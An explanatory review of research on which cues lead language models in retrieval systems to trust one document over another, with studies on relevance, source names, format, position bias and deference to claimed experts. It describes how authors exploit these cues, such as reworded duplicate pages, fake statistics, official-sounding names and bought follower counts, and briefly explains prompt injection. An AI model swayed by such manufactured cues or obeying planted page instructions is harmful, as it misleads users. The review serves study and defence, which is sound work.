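# Which cues language models use to judge whether a source is trustworthy, and how documents exploit them

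## What it means for a language model to trust a document

A language model is a program that writes by calculating, piece by piece, which text is likely to come next. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and its knowledge stops growing when training ends. It lacks yesterday's news and a client's private files. Many products that answer questions therefore search for documents, then have the model write an answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the default way to adapt a model to knowledge it did not learn in training. A model's context is the text it receives when it answers.

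Documents in the same context often contradict each other. Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when two texts, or a text and the model's training, give incompatible answers. The model's answer then depends partly on cues, which are features of a document that change how much the model relies on it. Anyone who writes a document can change many of these cues.

### From a question to a cited answer

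Suppose someone asks how long the battery lasts in a Velmora, an imaginary electric bicycle. The manufacturer claims nine years on its website, but owners in a forum report about five.

Before a user asks anything, the system converts web pages into plain text, cuts them into passages and stores the passages in an index. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which describes a typical pipeline in seven stages, recommends storing headings, dates and authorship with each passage. If a system doesn't do this, the model may receive the nine-year figure without the manufacturer's name.

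The system may first reword the question or split it into parts. Some systems have a model draft a made-up answer and search with that, because a useful document tends to look more like an answer than like a question. The search either matches exact words, which works well for product names, or compares meanings. To compare meanings, a program turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers and looks for passages whose lists are close to the question's. It can then find "the pack survived five winters" even though the question contains none of those words. Many systems use both methods. A slower program then ranks the candidates again and keeps only a few. *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) kept the 20 best passages for each question and gave the model five. The system usually pastes the question and the chosen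 passages into one prompt, and the model writes its answer, often with a citation for each claim.

The manufacturer controls only its own pages, but those pages pass through every step. For search and ranking, it can use the words of the question and state the answer outright. For selection, it can publish the figure on several sites in slightly different wording, since a filter catches identical passages more easily than reworded ones. Once a passage reaches the model, anything in it may influence the model, including the name at the top, the tone, the numbers, and any sentence that looks like an instruction. For the last steps, writing and citing, the manufacturer can supply a sentence that is ready to quote.

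Newer systems give a document's author another way to influence the model. In agentic retrieval, the model decides whether to search, which words to use and when to stop, and Tang and colleagues explain that it makes these decisions in light of what it has already found. A page from the first search can therefore influence the second, or make a second search seem unnecessary.

A citation at the end of an answer doesn't prove that the model relied on the cited page, because the model may have known the answer from training and attached a suitable page afterwards. Tang and colleagues argue that crediting the page with a correct answer requires showing that the model could not answer correctly without it and that the page changed the answer. This is a good reason for experimenters to invent facts that no model can have learned in training, such as the battery life of a bicycle that does not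 exist.

### Four ways to rely on a document

Researchers can study whether a language model trusts a document without deciding whether the model believes anything. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) measures "source preferences" without treating models as having preferences of their own. Under a behavioural definition, a model trusts a document to the extent that the document changes the model's output, which can happen in four ways.

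The model can adopt the document's answer and write "nine years". It can also shift a numerical estimate towards the document's figure without going all the way. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, put a number on this with a Source Preference Index, which they adapted from research on how people take advice:

SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

Here ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the figure from the source under study, and c is the mean of the figures from the other sources that give one. If the owners' reports average five years, the manufacturer's figure is nine and the model's estimate is eight, the index is (8 − 5) / (9 − 5) = 0.75. An index of 0 means that the model's estimate equals the mean of the other sources, and 1 means that it equals the manufacturer's figure.

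Third, the model can repeat a document's claim or recommend what the document promotes. "The manufacturer promises nine years" repeats a claim without endorsing it, though a hurried reader may miss the difference. A shopping assistant that puts the Velmora at the top of its list is recommending it. Finally, the model can obey the document, for instance by following an instruction for AI systems to add a link. A single answer can score high on one of these measures and low on another, so a figure for "trust" means little unless the reader knows which behaviour the experimenter counted.

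A document can exploit a model by persuading it of something false or by getting it to obey instructions. A model that has been persuaded is still doing the task the user gave it, but with bad evidence. A model that obeys instructions in a page is doing a different task. Security researchers call this second kind of exploitation prompt injection, and it is possible because the model receives the user's words and the page's words in the same stream of text. The two kinds need different defences. A system that only answers questions has no need to follow instructions in the pages it finds, so in principle it could ignore them all. It still has to rely on some of the claims in those pages to answer the question.

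### The families of cue

Most of the features that researchers have tested fall into six families.

| Family | What varies | With the imaginary bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How closely the text matches the question | A page that has the question as its heading |
| Source label | The name, web address or description that shows where a text comes from | A consumer test institute or a forum username |
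| Register | The vocabulary and tone typical of a kind of writing | Sample sizes and error margins around "nine years" |
| Repetition | How often a claim appears in the context | The same figure in three of five passages |
| Position | Where a text stands in the list | The manufacturer's page comes first |
| Format | Layout and document type | A specification sheet in place of a paragraph |

Real documents mix label, register and format cues. Institutional framing, which presents a claim as coming from an official or professional body or in the format such a body uses, can combine all three.

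Relying on such features is often sensible. A test institute probably knows more about batteries than a stranger does, and three owners who measured independently are better evidence than one. But an author can often produce these features without the expertise or evidence that normally comes with them. For example, an author can write "n = 2,400" in a second without spending years testing 2,400 batteries.

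### What psychologists had already measured

In the basic experiment, Hovland and Weiss (1951, *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*) gave students in a Yale history course booklets with articles on four disputed topics, including whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine. Some booklets named the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as the source of the submarine article, and others named *Pravda*, the Soviet newspaper, as the source of the same text. In a questionnaire five days earlier, about 94 per cent of the class had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, and about 1 per cent had rated *Pravda* trustworthy.

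Across the four topics, a net 23.0 per cent of readings moved the student's opinion towards the article when the named source was trusted, and 6.6 per cent when it was not. The main analysis included only 61 students, and the effect varied by topic. The gap was 36 points for submarines, but on the future of cinemas a film-gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine. Students answered 84.0 and 81.5 per cent of questions correctly on a factual quiz, so the name affected their opinions but had little effect on how much they learned. Four weeks later the gap in opinion had closed. Hovland and Weiss suggested that students had stopped connecting the content with its source, though later researchers have struggled to reproduce the delayed gain in persuasion for distrusted sources. Hovland and Weiss also acknowledged in a footnote that, without a neutral condition, they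 could not tell whether the trusted names had helped or the distrusted names had hurt.

Tseng and Fogg (1999) later distinguished four kinds of credibility in *Credibility and Computing Technology*, treating it as something people perceive rather than a property of the object itself. Presumed credibility comes from general assumptions, such as that friends tell the truth and car salespeople may not. Reputed credibility comes from third parties who award a prize or a title. Surface credibility comes from simple inspection of features such as a web page's design or a speaker's choice of words, and experienced credibility comes from dealing with someone over time. The first two correspond roughly to source labels, and surface credibility to register and format. Experienced credibility has no close counterpart for a model that reads a page once and keeps no record of whether the page's earlier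 claims proved true.

Tseng and Fogg also distinguish the gullibility error, which is believing something that is not credible, from the incredulity error, which is rejecting something that is. Judging a remedy requires measuring both, because a model that distrusts everything will also make fewer gullibility errors.

A third idea is epistemic vigilance, the term that the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues used in 2010 for the human capacity to evaluate what others say. Listeners judge whether the speaker is competent and means well, and whether the content is consistent with itself and with what they already know. Pradhan and Goley apply this distinction between speaker and content to language models. A claim can pass one check and fail the other, as when a respected analyst reports a number that cannot be right.

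### How to test a single cue

An experimenter can test whether a source label affects a model's answer by changing only the label. For example, two short notes on the Velmora might be identical except that one says nine years and the other says five. The experimenter asks the model to choose between the two answers and measures the probability it assigns to "nine". The figures below are invented.

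| Order of the notes | No labels | "Nine" from a test institute, "five" from a forum user | Labels exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nine" first | 70% | 85% | 45% |
| "Nine" second | 40% | 65% | 25% |
| Average | 55% | 75% | 35% |

The institute's name raises the probability of "nine" by an average of 20 percentage points, from 55 to 75 per cent. Exchanging the labels, a swap test, lowers it by the same amount. An experimenter who had run only the condition that gave 85 per cent would have greatly overestimated the label's effect, because the probability was already 70 per cent in that order without a label.

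Schuster and colleagues did this on a large scale, with 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional subjects such as people, buildings and organisations. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, and 13 models saw every pair in both orders. The researchers subtracted the probability of an answer without source names from its probability with them. The unlabelled version provides the neutral condition that the Yale experiment lacked, and the table format removes differences of style. This precision comes with less realism, since the models pick a letter without reasoning first or writing any free text. Pradhan and Goley stay closer to ordinary use, with a workplace chat in which four sources disagree about a number. They rewrite only one source's message to test how a claim's presentation affects the estimate.

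Both orders are necessary because of position bias, a model's tendency to favour an option because of its position in the list. The size of this bias depends heavily on the model and the task. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) placed one document containing the answer among 20 and moved it from the front of the list to the back. On English questions, accuracy at the best and worst positions differed by 6.8 percentage points for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, and by 2.1 for the much larger GPT-5.2. Multiple-choice questions produced more extreme results. With one style of prompt, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell by 56.9 points when the correct option moved from (A) to (B). Models that write out long reasoning before they answer showed almost no position bias.

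Position can still affect which document a model trusts. In those tests only one document or option was right, so a capable model could find it wherever it appeared. When two documents contradict each other and nothing else separates them, even a slight preference for one position can decide which the model believes. Schuster and colleagues found strong position bias in many of their models under those conditions. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models increasingly favoured candidates near the front of a list as the number of candidates grew, although the correct answers were spread evenly. The effect was strongest in smaller models. Training may add to the bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports position bias in reward models, which score a model's answers during training and could pass the bias on to it.

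Asking a model directly which of two sources it trusts takes much less work than observing how it answers when they conflict. But the question gives only the sources' names, without the competing claims, repetition or persuasive tone that may be present when trust affects an answer, and the reply may only repeat what people generally write about such sources. Researchers therefore distinguish a stated preference, the source a model names when asked, from a revealed preference, the source its answers follow. The two usually agree in direction, but they pointed in significantly opposite directions in 38 of the 195 comparisons Schuster and colleagues made.

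## Relevance against style in conflicting web pages

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) tested whether a page's relevance to the question or its style matters more to a language model when real web pages disagree. The models relied heavily on relevance and largely ignored features that people look for, such as scientific references or a neutral tone. Later studies support the result about relevance, but style matters more than the 2024 experiment suggested.

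### How ConflictingQA works

Wan and colleagues built the ConflictingQA dataset from yes/no questions that web pages answer differently, such as "is aspartame linked to cancer". GPT-4 wrote the questions in categories ranging from pharmacology to ufology. Another model turned each question into statements for and against, and the researchers searched Google for both and took the top 20 pages from each search. Because a search for "aspartame is safe" also returns pages that call it dangerous, two models labeled each page with the answer it supported, and the researchers kept only the pages on which the models agreed.

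The researchers then cut each page to one passage of at most 512 tokens, the word fragments that models read, using a search program called TAS-B to pick the passage closest in meaning to the question. They left out web addresses, dates and page headings, so a model could tell a government page from a blog only by its text. The version for LLaMA-2 Chat had 238 questions and 2,208 passages.

In each trial, a model read one passage for "yes" and one for "no", and had to give one of those answers. A passage's win rate is the share of its trials in which the model gave that passage's answer. For a passage p that supports "yes" on question q:

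WR(p, q) = E[ 1( f(p, p′, q) = yes ) ]

Here p′ is a passage that supports "no", and f is the model's answer after reading both passages. The term 1(…) equals 1 if that answer is "yes" and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over the opposing passages. Every pair appeared in both orders because of position bias, and a passage was included only if it was paired with at least five different opposing passages.

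Suppose the question is whether a Velmora battery lasts nine years. The manufacturer's page answers "yes", five owners' pages answer "no", and a model gives these invented answers:

| Opposing page | Manufacturer's page first | Manufacturer's page second |
|---|---|---|
| Owner A | yes | yes |
| Owner B | yes | no |
| Owner C | yes | yes |
| Owner D | no | no |
| Owner E | yes | yes |

The model's answer matches the manufacturer's in 7 of 10 trials, so the manufacturer's page has a win rate of 0.7. Without owner D, the win rate would be 7/8, or 0.875. A page's win rate therefore also depends on which pages it is compared with.

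### What won, and which edits helped

The experiment tested GPT-4, Claude Instant and three open models, all from 2023. In every model except GPT-4, passages whose meaning was closer to the question won clearly more often. Passages that shared a longer run of words with the question also did somewhat better. Readability, which the researchers calculated from the length of sentences and words, had no relation to the win rate. GPT-4's result is hard to interpret because its analysis included only 38 passages, compared with 242 to 334 for the other models.

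The researchers also showed models a single passage and asked them to rate its credibility from one to five. These ratings had little to do with which passages won.

Pages that match a question closely may be better in other ways too, so Wan and colleagues also edited the "yes" passages and measured their win rates again. Six edits changed the style by adding background information, scientific references or an author's contact details, or by making the text more confident, more technical or more objective. Four others aimed to increase relevance by adding keywords, rewriting the passage around the question, inserting a sentence that made the passage's answer obvious, or putting a line at the top stating that the text was about the question.

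Any edit might change a model's answers a little, regardless of its content. As a control, the researchers added "Thanks for reading!" to the end of each passage, which barely affects style or relevance. If the control raised the manufacturer's win rate from 0.70 to 0.72 and the line at the top raised it from 0.70 to 0.80, the line's effect would be 8 percentage points rather than 10.

Compared with this control, the style edits either had no effect on the win rate or lowered it, while the relevance edits raised it substantially. The line at the top best isolates the effect of relevance because it adds no evidence and takes no side. The inserted sentence increases relevance but also states the claim more plainly.

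The style edits are harder to interpret. In one published example, the edit for objectivity changed "probably more secure" to "may offer more secure communication". This weakens the claim as well as changing the tone. If the model then favors a conflicting passage, the weaker claim may be the reason, so the result doesn't show that objectivity has no effect.

The manufacturer could exploit this by putting a buyer's question at the top of its page. Honest authors also use questions as headings to help readers, so a search system can't treat such a heading as a sign of manipulation.

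### Limits of the 2024 experiment

The models read only two passages and could not give a nuanced answer, whereas a real assistant might describe both sides. The prompt also told them to use only the supplied text, which was meant to keep their own views from affecting the answer. In ordinary use those views can be strong. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) asked leading models about contentious issues in *MillStone* before showing them any arguments. In 222 of 575 combinations of model and issue, the model took the same side at least 95 per cent of the time. Human-written arguments still changed the models' stance on many issues.

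Some conflicts in ConflictingQA come from vague questions. For example, pages give different answers about whether coral snakes live in Africa because some are about Old World species and others are about New World species.

Triedman and Shmatikov also object that the questions are not neutrally worded, and models tend to agree with whatever a question suggests. This is a fair criticism of the dataset as a measure of how open-minded models are. It matters less for the results on edits, because each edited passage was tested with the same question as its control. Slanted wording could hide an effect if a model was already nearly certain, but it is unlikely to have created one.

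### Style and format in newer models

The best recent check on relevance uses arguments whose effect on people is known. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, users post an opinion, invite objections and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each containing one that had persuaded the poster and one that had not. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, took the poster's role and judged each reply separately.

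The researchers report odds ratios, where a figure above 1 means that replies with more of a feature persuaded more often.

| Feature of the reply | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Words that differ from the original post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Lists or other formatting | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| Definite, confident wording | 1.07 | 1.01 (no reliable effect) |

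People responded to new material, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the post. The models' preference resembles the 2024 result on relevance, although here relevance is measured against a whole post rather than a question. Confident wording again had no effect on the models. Length, links and formatting correlated with success, but nobody added or removed them experimentally, so they may only be signs of better arguments.

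An experiment on older models supports that explanation for length. In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 two passages containing the same correct answer and asked which one they had mainly used. Passages of more than 300 words had no consistent advantage. GPT-3.5 usually chose passages that a model had written specifically to fit the question, naming them 86 per cent of the time on one set of questions and 75 per cent on another. LLaMA-2 showed no consistent preference for these passages, naming them 38 and 57 per cent of the time.

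Other marks of quality can change how sure a model sounds. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o science questions and evidence containing the right answer. They varied whether the evidence came from an authoritative source, how detailed and recent it was, and whether it rested on a controlled experiment. The models reported more confidence when the evidence looked stronger, but their answers did not always become more accurate. Triedman and Shmatikov cite work on the commercial rewriting of web pages, in which adding statistics and quotations was highly effective at raising a page's rank in AI search.

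Layout also matters. In *Format as a Prior*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) started with 12,000 pairs of contradictory claims, each with its own supporting evidence. They presented the evidence as plain text, a table, an infobox like those beside Wikipedia articles, or a knowledge graph, which lists facts as subject, relation and object. They also removed claims that were already part of a model's knowledge and shuffled the order.

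The ten models, most of them small, generally favoured plain text and knowledge graphs over tables and infoboxes. Within a single format, they tended to favour evidence with more entries, such as a table with twelve rows over one with four. The models acknowledged both claims in only 3 to 24 per cent of answers when the formats differed, but did so much more often when both pieces of evidence were plain text. A model might therefore favour an owner's paragraph about the Velmora over a specification sheet simply because the sheet is a table, though adding rows to the sheet could help.

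A document's file format can cause errors before a system judges whether to trust the content. *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) reports that changing a document's format cut the accuracy of AI document systems by up to 56 per cent. The worst format differed between systems, which suggests that how each system processes files is partly responsible.

None of these later studies repeats the 2024 edits on a current model, so the evidence that relevance still matters is reasonably good but indirect. The broader claim that models ignore style no longer fits the results on format.

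### Do models prefer text written by AI?

AI-written pages already reach these systems in large numbers. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. A detector classified about 16 per cent of the pages the systems cited as AI-generated. The study did not measure how common such pages were among those the systems could have cited, so it does not show whether the systems prefer them.

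Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave models two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked which item to recommend. Human judges compared the same kinds of description without knowing who had written them. The table shows how often each group chose the AI-written version.

| Item | Models, GPT-4 text | People, GPT-4 text | Models, GPT-3.5 text | People, GPT-3.5 text |
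|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The comparison with people matters because the AI descriptions might be better. The gap for products is large enough to be hard to dismiss, although only 13 people took part in the whole study. The film result is weaker evidence about style because the models wrote their summaries from the title and year alone, so the summaries could also differ from the human ones in content.

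A model might be favouring its own writing in particular. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the fact that the same five models had both written and chosen descriptions, and fitted this equation to the results:

y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + γ[i = j] + e_ij

Here y_ij is how often model j chose text by model i over the human version, and μ is the overall level. The term a_i is the general appeal of model i's writing, b_j is model j's general preference for AI text, and e_ij is the unexplained remainder. The bracket equals 1 when the writer and chooser are the same model and 0 otherwise, so γ measures any extra preference for a model's own text.

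For products, models chose their own text 78.8 per cent of the time and other models' text 77.5 per cent, so γ was 1.3 percentage points. Across all three kinds of item it was 1.9 points (95 per cent interval −0.8 to 4.6). A preference of five points would very probably have been detected. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77 and 95 per cent of the time, so an author who wants to appeal to several of these models may need only one text. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, but the calculation uses Laurito and colleagues' public data. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

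The preference for AI-written text is much weaker when a model has to find an answer instead of choosing an item. Chen, Jin and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 rated AI rewrites above human passages when asked about general quality, but not when asked how well a passage answered the question. LLaMA-2 still favoured the rewrites. When the models answered from two passages, neither showed a clear overall preference for its own text, and both usually chose a true human passage over a false one they had written.

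More recent studies found similar results. Ross, Koopman and colleagues (2026), in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines*, compared different ways of rewriting or shortening retrieved documents. Whether an AI had produced a version made no difference to accuracy once they accounted for how much of the answer that version kept. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found that an AI judge of relevance did not give documents higher scores after an AI had rewritten them.

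### Why search programs favour AI-written passages

The preference for AI-written text can also enter earlier, when a search program selects the passages the model will see. Dai and colleagues named this source bias, according to *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026). In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), Huang, Bi and colleagues traced much of it to training. They tested 13 search programs on 14 datasets that paired human passages with AI versions of the same content. The five programs trained mainly on examples labelled as relevant favoured the AI version in nearly every case, while the other eight gave mixed results.

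The researchers then gave three of those eight the same kind of training, and all three shifted towards AI text. They measured preference on a scale from −1, where AI passages fill the top five places, to 1, where human passages do. On one dataset, the program Contriever fell from 0.280 to 0.012.

Their explanation involves perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. If the model gave every word a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. Passages labelled as relevant tend to have lower perplexity than the rest of the collection, and so does AI-written text. A program can therefore learn to treat predictable prose as a sign of relevance.

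TAS-B, which Wan and colleagues used to measure relevance, is one of the five programs that favoured AI text, so its similarity scores don't measure relevance alone. But the correlation between perplexity and TAS-B's scores was only −0.022, and the effect of the line at the top of a passage doesn't depend on those scores.

Huang and colleagues tested two remedies. One balances the training examples so that relevant and irrelevant passages are similarly fluent. The other needs no retraining and removes the part of each passage's numerical representation that reflects surface features such as fluency. Both reduced the bias towards AI-written text.

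## Source labels and repetition, tested with invented newspapers and agencies

Schuster and colleagues used paired tables to isolate the effect of a source's name, which the ConflictingQA experiment could not measure because its passages carried no web addresses or page headings. The 13 models they tested favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users, but showing a less trusted source twice could reverse that preference.

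### Why the newspapers are invented

Suppose a model reads that a bridge in Berlin opened in 1896, according to the *New York Times*, and in 1898, according to a forum user. If it answers 1896, it may have learned in training that newspapers are usually more careful than forum users, that the *New York Times* is careful, or that the bridge opened in 1896. Tests can rule out the last two explanations by inventing both the newspaper and the facts.

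The facts come from NeoQA, a collection of fictional entries that follow ordinary calendars and units of measurement. Schuster and colleagues made the 7,440 pairs by creating rival versions of 373 entries. They changed budgets and other numbers by up to 20 per cent, moved exact dates by up to a year, and had a model propose alternatives for details such as a person's profession. One of the researchers checked every alternative by hand. Without source names, the models chose the altered version between 48.7 and 53.6 per cent of the time, so neither version was noticeably more plausible.

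The researchers named the newspapers by inserting fictional places into common patterns from real American titles, such as "The … Herald". The agencies got names like "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights". Social media users had handles made of two random words and four digits, and individuals had common American names, excluding any full name with its own Wikipedia page. Every model sorted at least 98 per cent of the names it was shown into the right category.

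None of these agencies exists, and the models could not look them up, but an official-sounding name was enough for the models to trust them. A deployed system can do better if it also gives the model the source's web address, since an official domain is harder to obtain than an official-sounding name.

### The source preference formula

For each pair of tables, A and B, the researchers read off the probability that the model assigned to each letter as its answer. Some probability goes to other words, so they first rescaled the two figures to add up to 1:

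P(A | C) = P′(A | C) / [P′(A | C) + P′(B | C)]

Here C is the pair of tables without sources, and P′ is the probability before rescaling. The source preference is the change when the same tables carry sources, written C′:

SP = P(A | C′) − P(A | C)

Suppose that, without sources, a model gives A a probability of 0.54 and B 0.36. Rescaled so that the two sum to 1, A's probability is 0.54 / 0.90 = 0.60. With a civil registry named above A and a social media user above B, the probabilities become 0.72 and 0.18, and A's rescaled probability rises to 0.80. The model's preference for the registry is therefore 20 percentage points. If the tables then swap order and the registry's version rises from 0.40 to 0.50, the preference in that order is 10 points, and the average over both orders is 15.

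This score can understate a preference. A model that already gives the first table 95 per cent, whatever it contains, can add only 5 points for a preferred source. Models with a stronger position bias tended to show weaker source preferences (a correlation of −0.4), so the true effect of the names may be larger than the scores indicate.

### Governments first, then newspapers

Every model's preferences were consistent, so a model that favoured government agencies over newspapers and newspapers over individuals also favoured agencies over individuals. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government agencies and newspapers above individuals and social media users. Agreement between the models' rankings was 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers combined the rankings using a voting method from elections, which placed government first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media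 users last. This order stayed the same when they reworded the instructions or changed the answer letters to numbers.

The government's lead may partly reflect how well the agencies suited the subjects. The researchers gave each kind of entry a suitable agency, such as a civil registry for people. A civil registry is a sensible authority on a date of birth, but it would be a less reliable source on a film's quality. Schuster and colleagues reject a single correct ranking for all contexts, because lobbyists can capture institutions and an individual can know more than an agency.

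All 13 models also favoured a table with any named source over one marked "No source available". Part of this effect comes from the phrase itself. When the researchers left it out, institutional names still helped with almost every model, but less so, and individuals' names had mixed effects.

Forcing a choice does not explain the ranking either, because 11 models produced the same order when they could also choose "Can't be answered". When neither table had a source, nothing separated the two versions, so this third option was the sensible one, but OLMo-2 7B gave it a probability of only 0.2 per cent. Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59.4 per cent without sources and 45.8 per cent with them.

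Among sources of the same type, all the models favoured the more popular ones. They preferred newspapers with a circulation of at least 25,000 to those with 5,000 or less, and social media users with at least 1,000 followers to those with fewer than 100. To check whether the models were responding to any large number, the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, and the preference disappeared. Authors can therefore exploit follower counts, which they can sometimes buy.

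Personal details mattered much less. Most models slightly favoured older people over younger ones, women over men, and people with an academic title over those without. They also slightly favoured newspapers from the same place as the subject. Handles based on a real-looking name had no consistent advantage over random ones.

### What models say about sources when asked

When asked directly which source is more credible, models usually express the same preference that their answers already show, but more strongly. Schuster and colleagues found a significant increase of this kind in 139 of 195 comparisons. In another 38, the preference reversed, mostly in models whose answers had shown unusual preferences. For example, only Gemma-3 27B and Llama-3.1 70B favoured younger people over older ones when the two made conflicting claims, but both named the older person when asked directly. Agreement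 between models rose from 0.59 to 0.77 with direct questions, as one would expect if the replies repeat conventional opinion.

Many studies of how models judge news outlets rely on direct questions. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2024) had eight models rate outlets. The models' ratings correlated more strongly with each other (0.81) than with those of human experts (0.59). Larger models more often declined to give a rating for lack of information, while smaller ones more often made something up. In *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, Prama and Islam report the same difference between larger and smaller models for that country's 20 most popular outlets.

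Models that agree more closely with experts don't necessarily judge sources better. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, found correlations of 0.80 to 0.93 between models' and experts' ratings of 47 American and German outlets. But two of the three models sometimes cited the website that had supplied the expert ratings, so they may have learned those ratings in training.

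Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, had six models classify 2,286 news sites as reliable or unreliable from the text of their homepages. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.86 against expert ratings, on a measure where 1 is perfect, and 0.78 when it saw only the web address. GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 with the text and 0.77 with only the address. Ratings of this kind mostly reflect what a model has learned about an outlet's name, and are weak evidence of whether a particular article is sound.

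The models also wrongly marked reliable right-leaning outlets as unreliable more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that a model's apparent political lean may come from agreeing with experts, whose ratings of American outlets are closer to Democrats' views than to Republicans'. Agreement with experts cannot explain the errors that Loru and colleagues measured against experts' own ratings.

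Stated and revealed preferences can also change from one generation of models to the next. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, first tested eight models in 2024. Asked to rate their trust on a scale from 1 to 100, each model rated human experts higher than algorithms, by an average of 5 to 31 points. Then the models saw ten past predictions from an expert and ten from an algorithm, and had to bet on one of the two predictors. One was right 90 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. The algorithm was the better predictor in half the trials, but the models bet on it more often than that, for example in 69.9 per cent of trials about students' performance.

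Only the betting test included a track record, which makes the contrast between the two tests harder to interpret. When Bo and colleagues repeated both tests in January 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, the models picked the better predictor more reliably. The average gap in stated trust was close to zero, and the newer models rated the algorithm higher more often than the earlier ones had.

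### Deference to a claimed expert

A label can present a source as expert without naming anyone. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) told four models how a group had answered a yes/no question. The group was made up of one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models, who all gave the same answer. That answer was chosen at random to be right in about half the cases, so it carried no useful information overall. The table shows how often the models gave the group's answer when all nine members were wrong.

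| Type of question | Nine experts | Nine language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Reasoning in several steps | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Nine friends had about the same influence as nine language models. For Llama 3.3 70B, Bajaj and Tiganj could also measure the change in probability on the reading questions. Nine mistaken experts multiplied the odds of the wrong answer by about 2,900 on average, nine language models by about 40 and nine friends by about 10. Even a 2,900-fold increase would not necessarily change the model's answer. If the odds against the wrong answer were 10,000 to 1 at first, they would still be more than 3 to 1 afterward.

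In a second test, one person and one language model gave opposite answers. The four models tested seldom changed their original answer. When they did, the new answer matched the person's in 81 to 95 per cent of cases if the person was an expert, depending on the type of question, but in only 28 to 40 per cent if the person was a friend.

The percentages in the table include questions that a model would have got wrong anyway. On reading comprehension, the four models made errors on 10 to 12 per cent of questions without hearing from any group. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, dealt with this problem by counting only questions that a model had first answered correctly. They then added one sentence claiming that somebody had chosen a particular wrong option:

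switch rate = (right at first, then chose the named wrong option) / (right at first, then gave any valid answer)

The study used 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages, and collected 220,000 answers. Each question kept the same wrong option, whoever had supposedly chosen it. Across the four models, the switch rate was 41.1 per cent when a sentence attributed that option to a subject expert, and 12.5 per cent when the option was attributed to most people who had seen the question. In other versions, the sentence described a source that is correct 20 or 90 per cent of the time.

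| Model | Subject expert | Most people | "Correct 20%" | "Correct 90%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | 9.1% | 7.4% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 12.9% | 2.6% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.0% | 20.4% | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.0% | 9.1% | 1.3% | 58.6% |

Gemma and Claude responded strongly to the stated accuracy, which seems reasonable, except that anyone can claim 90% accuracy. Qwen followed sources about equally often whether they were described as usually right or usually wrong. The lowest rates in the table may be partly noise, because Ravikiran and Vohra do not report how often a harmless extra sentence caused the same switch. But noise is unlikely to explain the gap between experts and the majority. All the models answered without extended reasoning, so they had little opportunity to check the expert's choice.

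Abandoning a correct answer can be reasonable. Without any added sentence, the models answered only 49.2 per cent of the questions correctly, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. A subject expert would often do better. The models switched more often on questions that other models found hard, which is consistent with deferring more when they were less sure. Accuracy was 84.9 per cent when the expert supposedly chose the right option and 30.0 per cent when the expert supposedly chose a wrong one, so a model that ignored every such claim would avoid the harm but lose the benefit. The weakness is that these claims change the models' answers so much even though the expert is unnamed, gives no reasons and may not exist.

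### Two sources or one source twice

The phrase "most people" had a modest effect in that experiment, but repeated text can have a large one. When two documents agree, the second adds evidence only if it is independent of the first. Suppose each forum user is right 70 per cent of the time and a question has two possible answers. One user's report makes an answer 70 per cent likely. A second, independent report of the same answer raises this to 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84 per cent, while a copy of the first report leaves it at 70 per cent.

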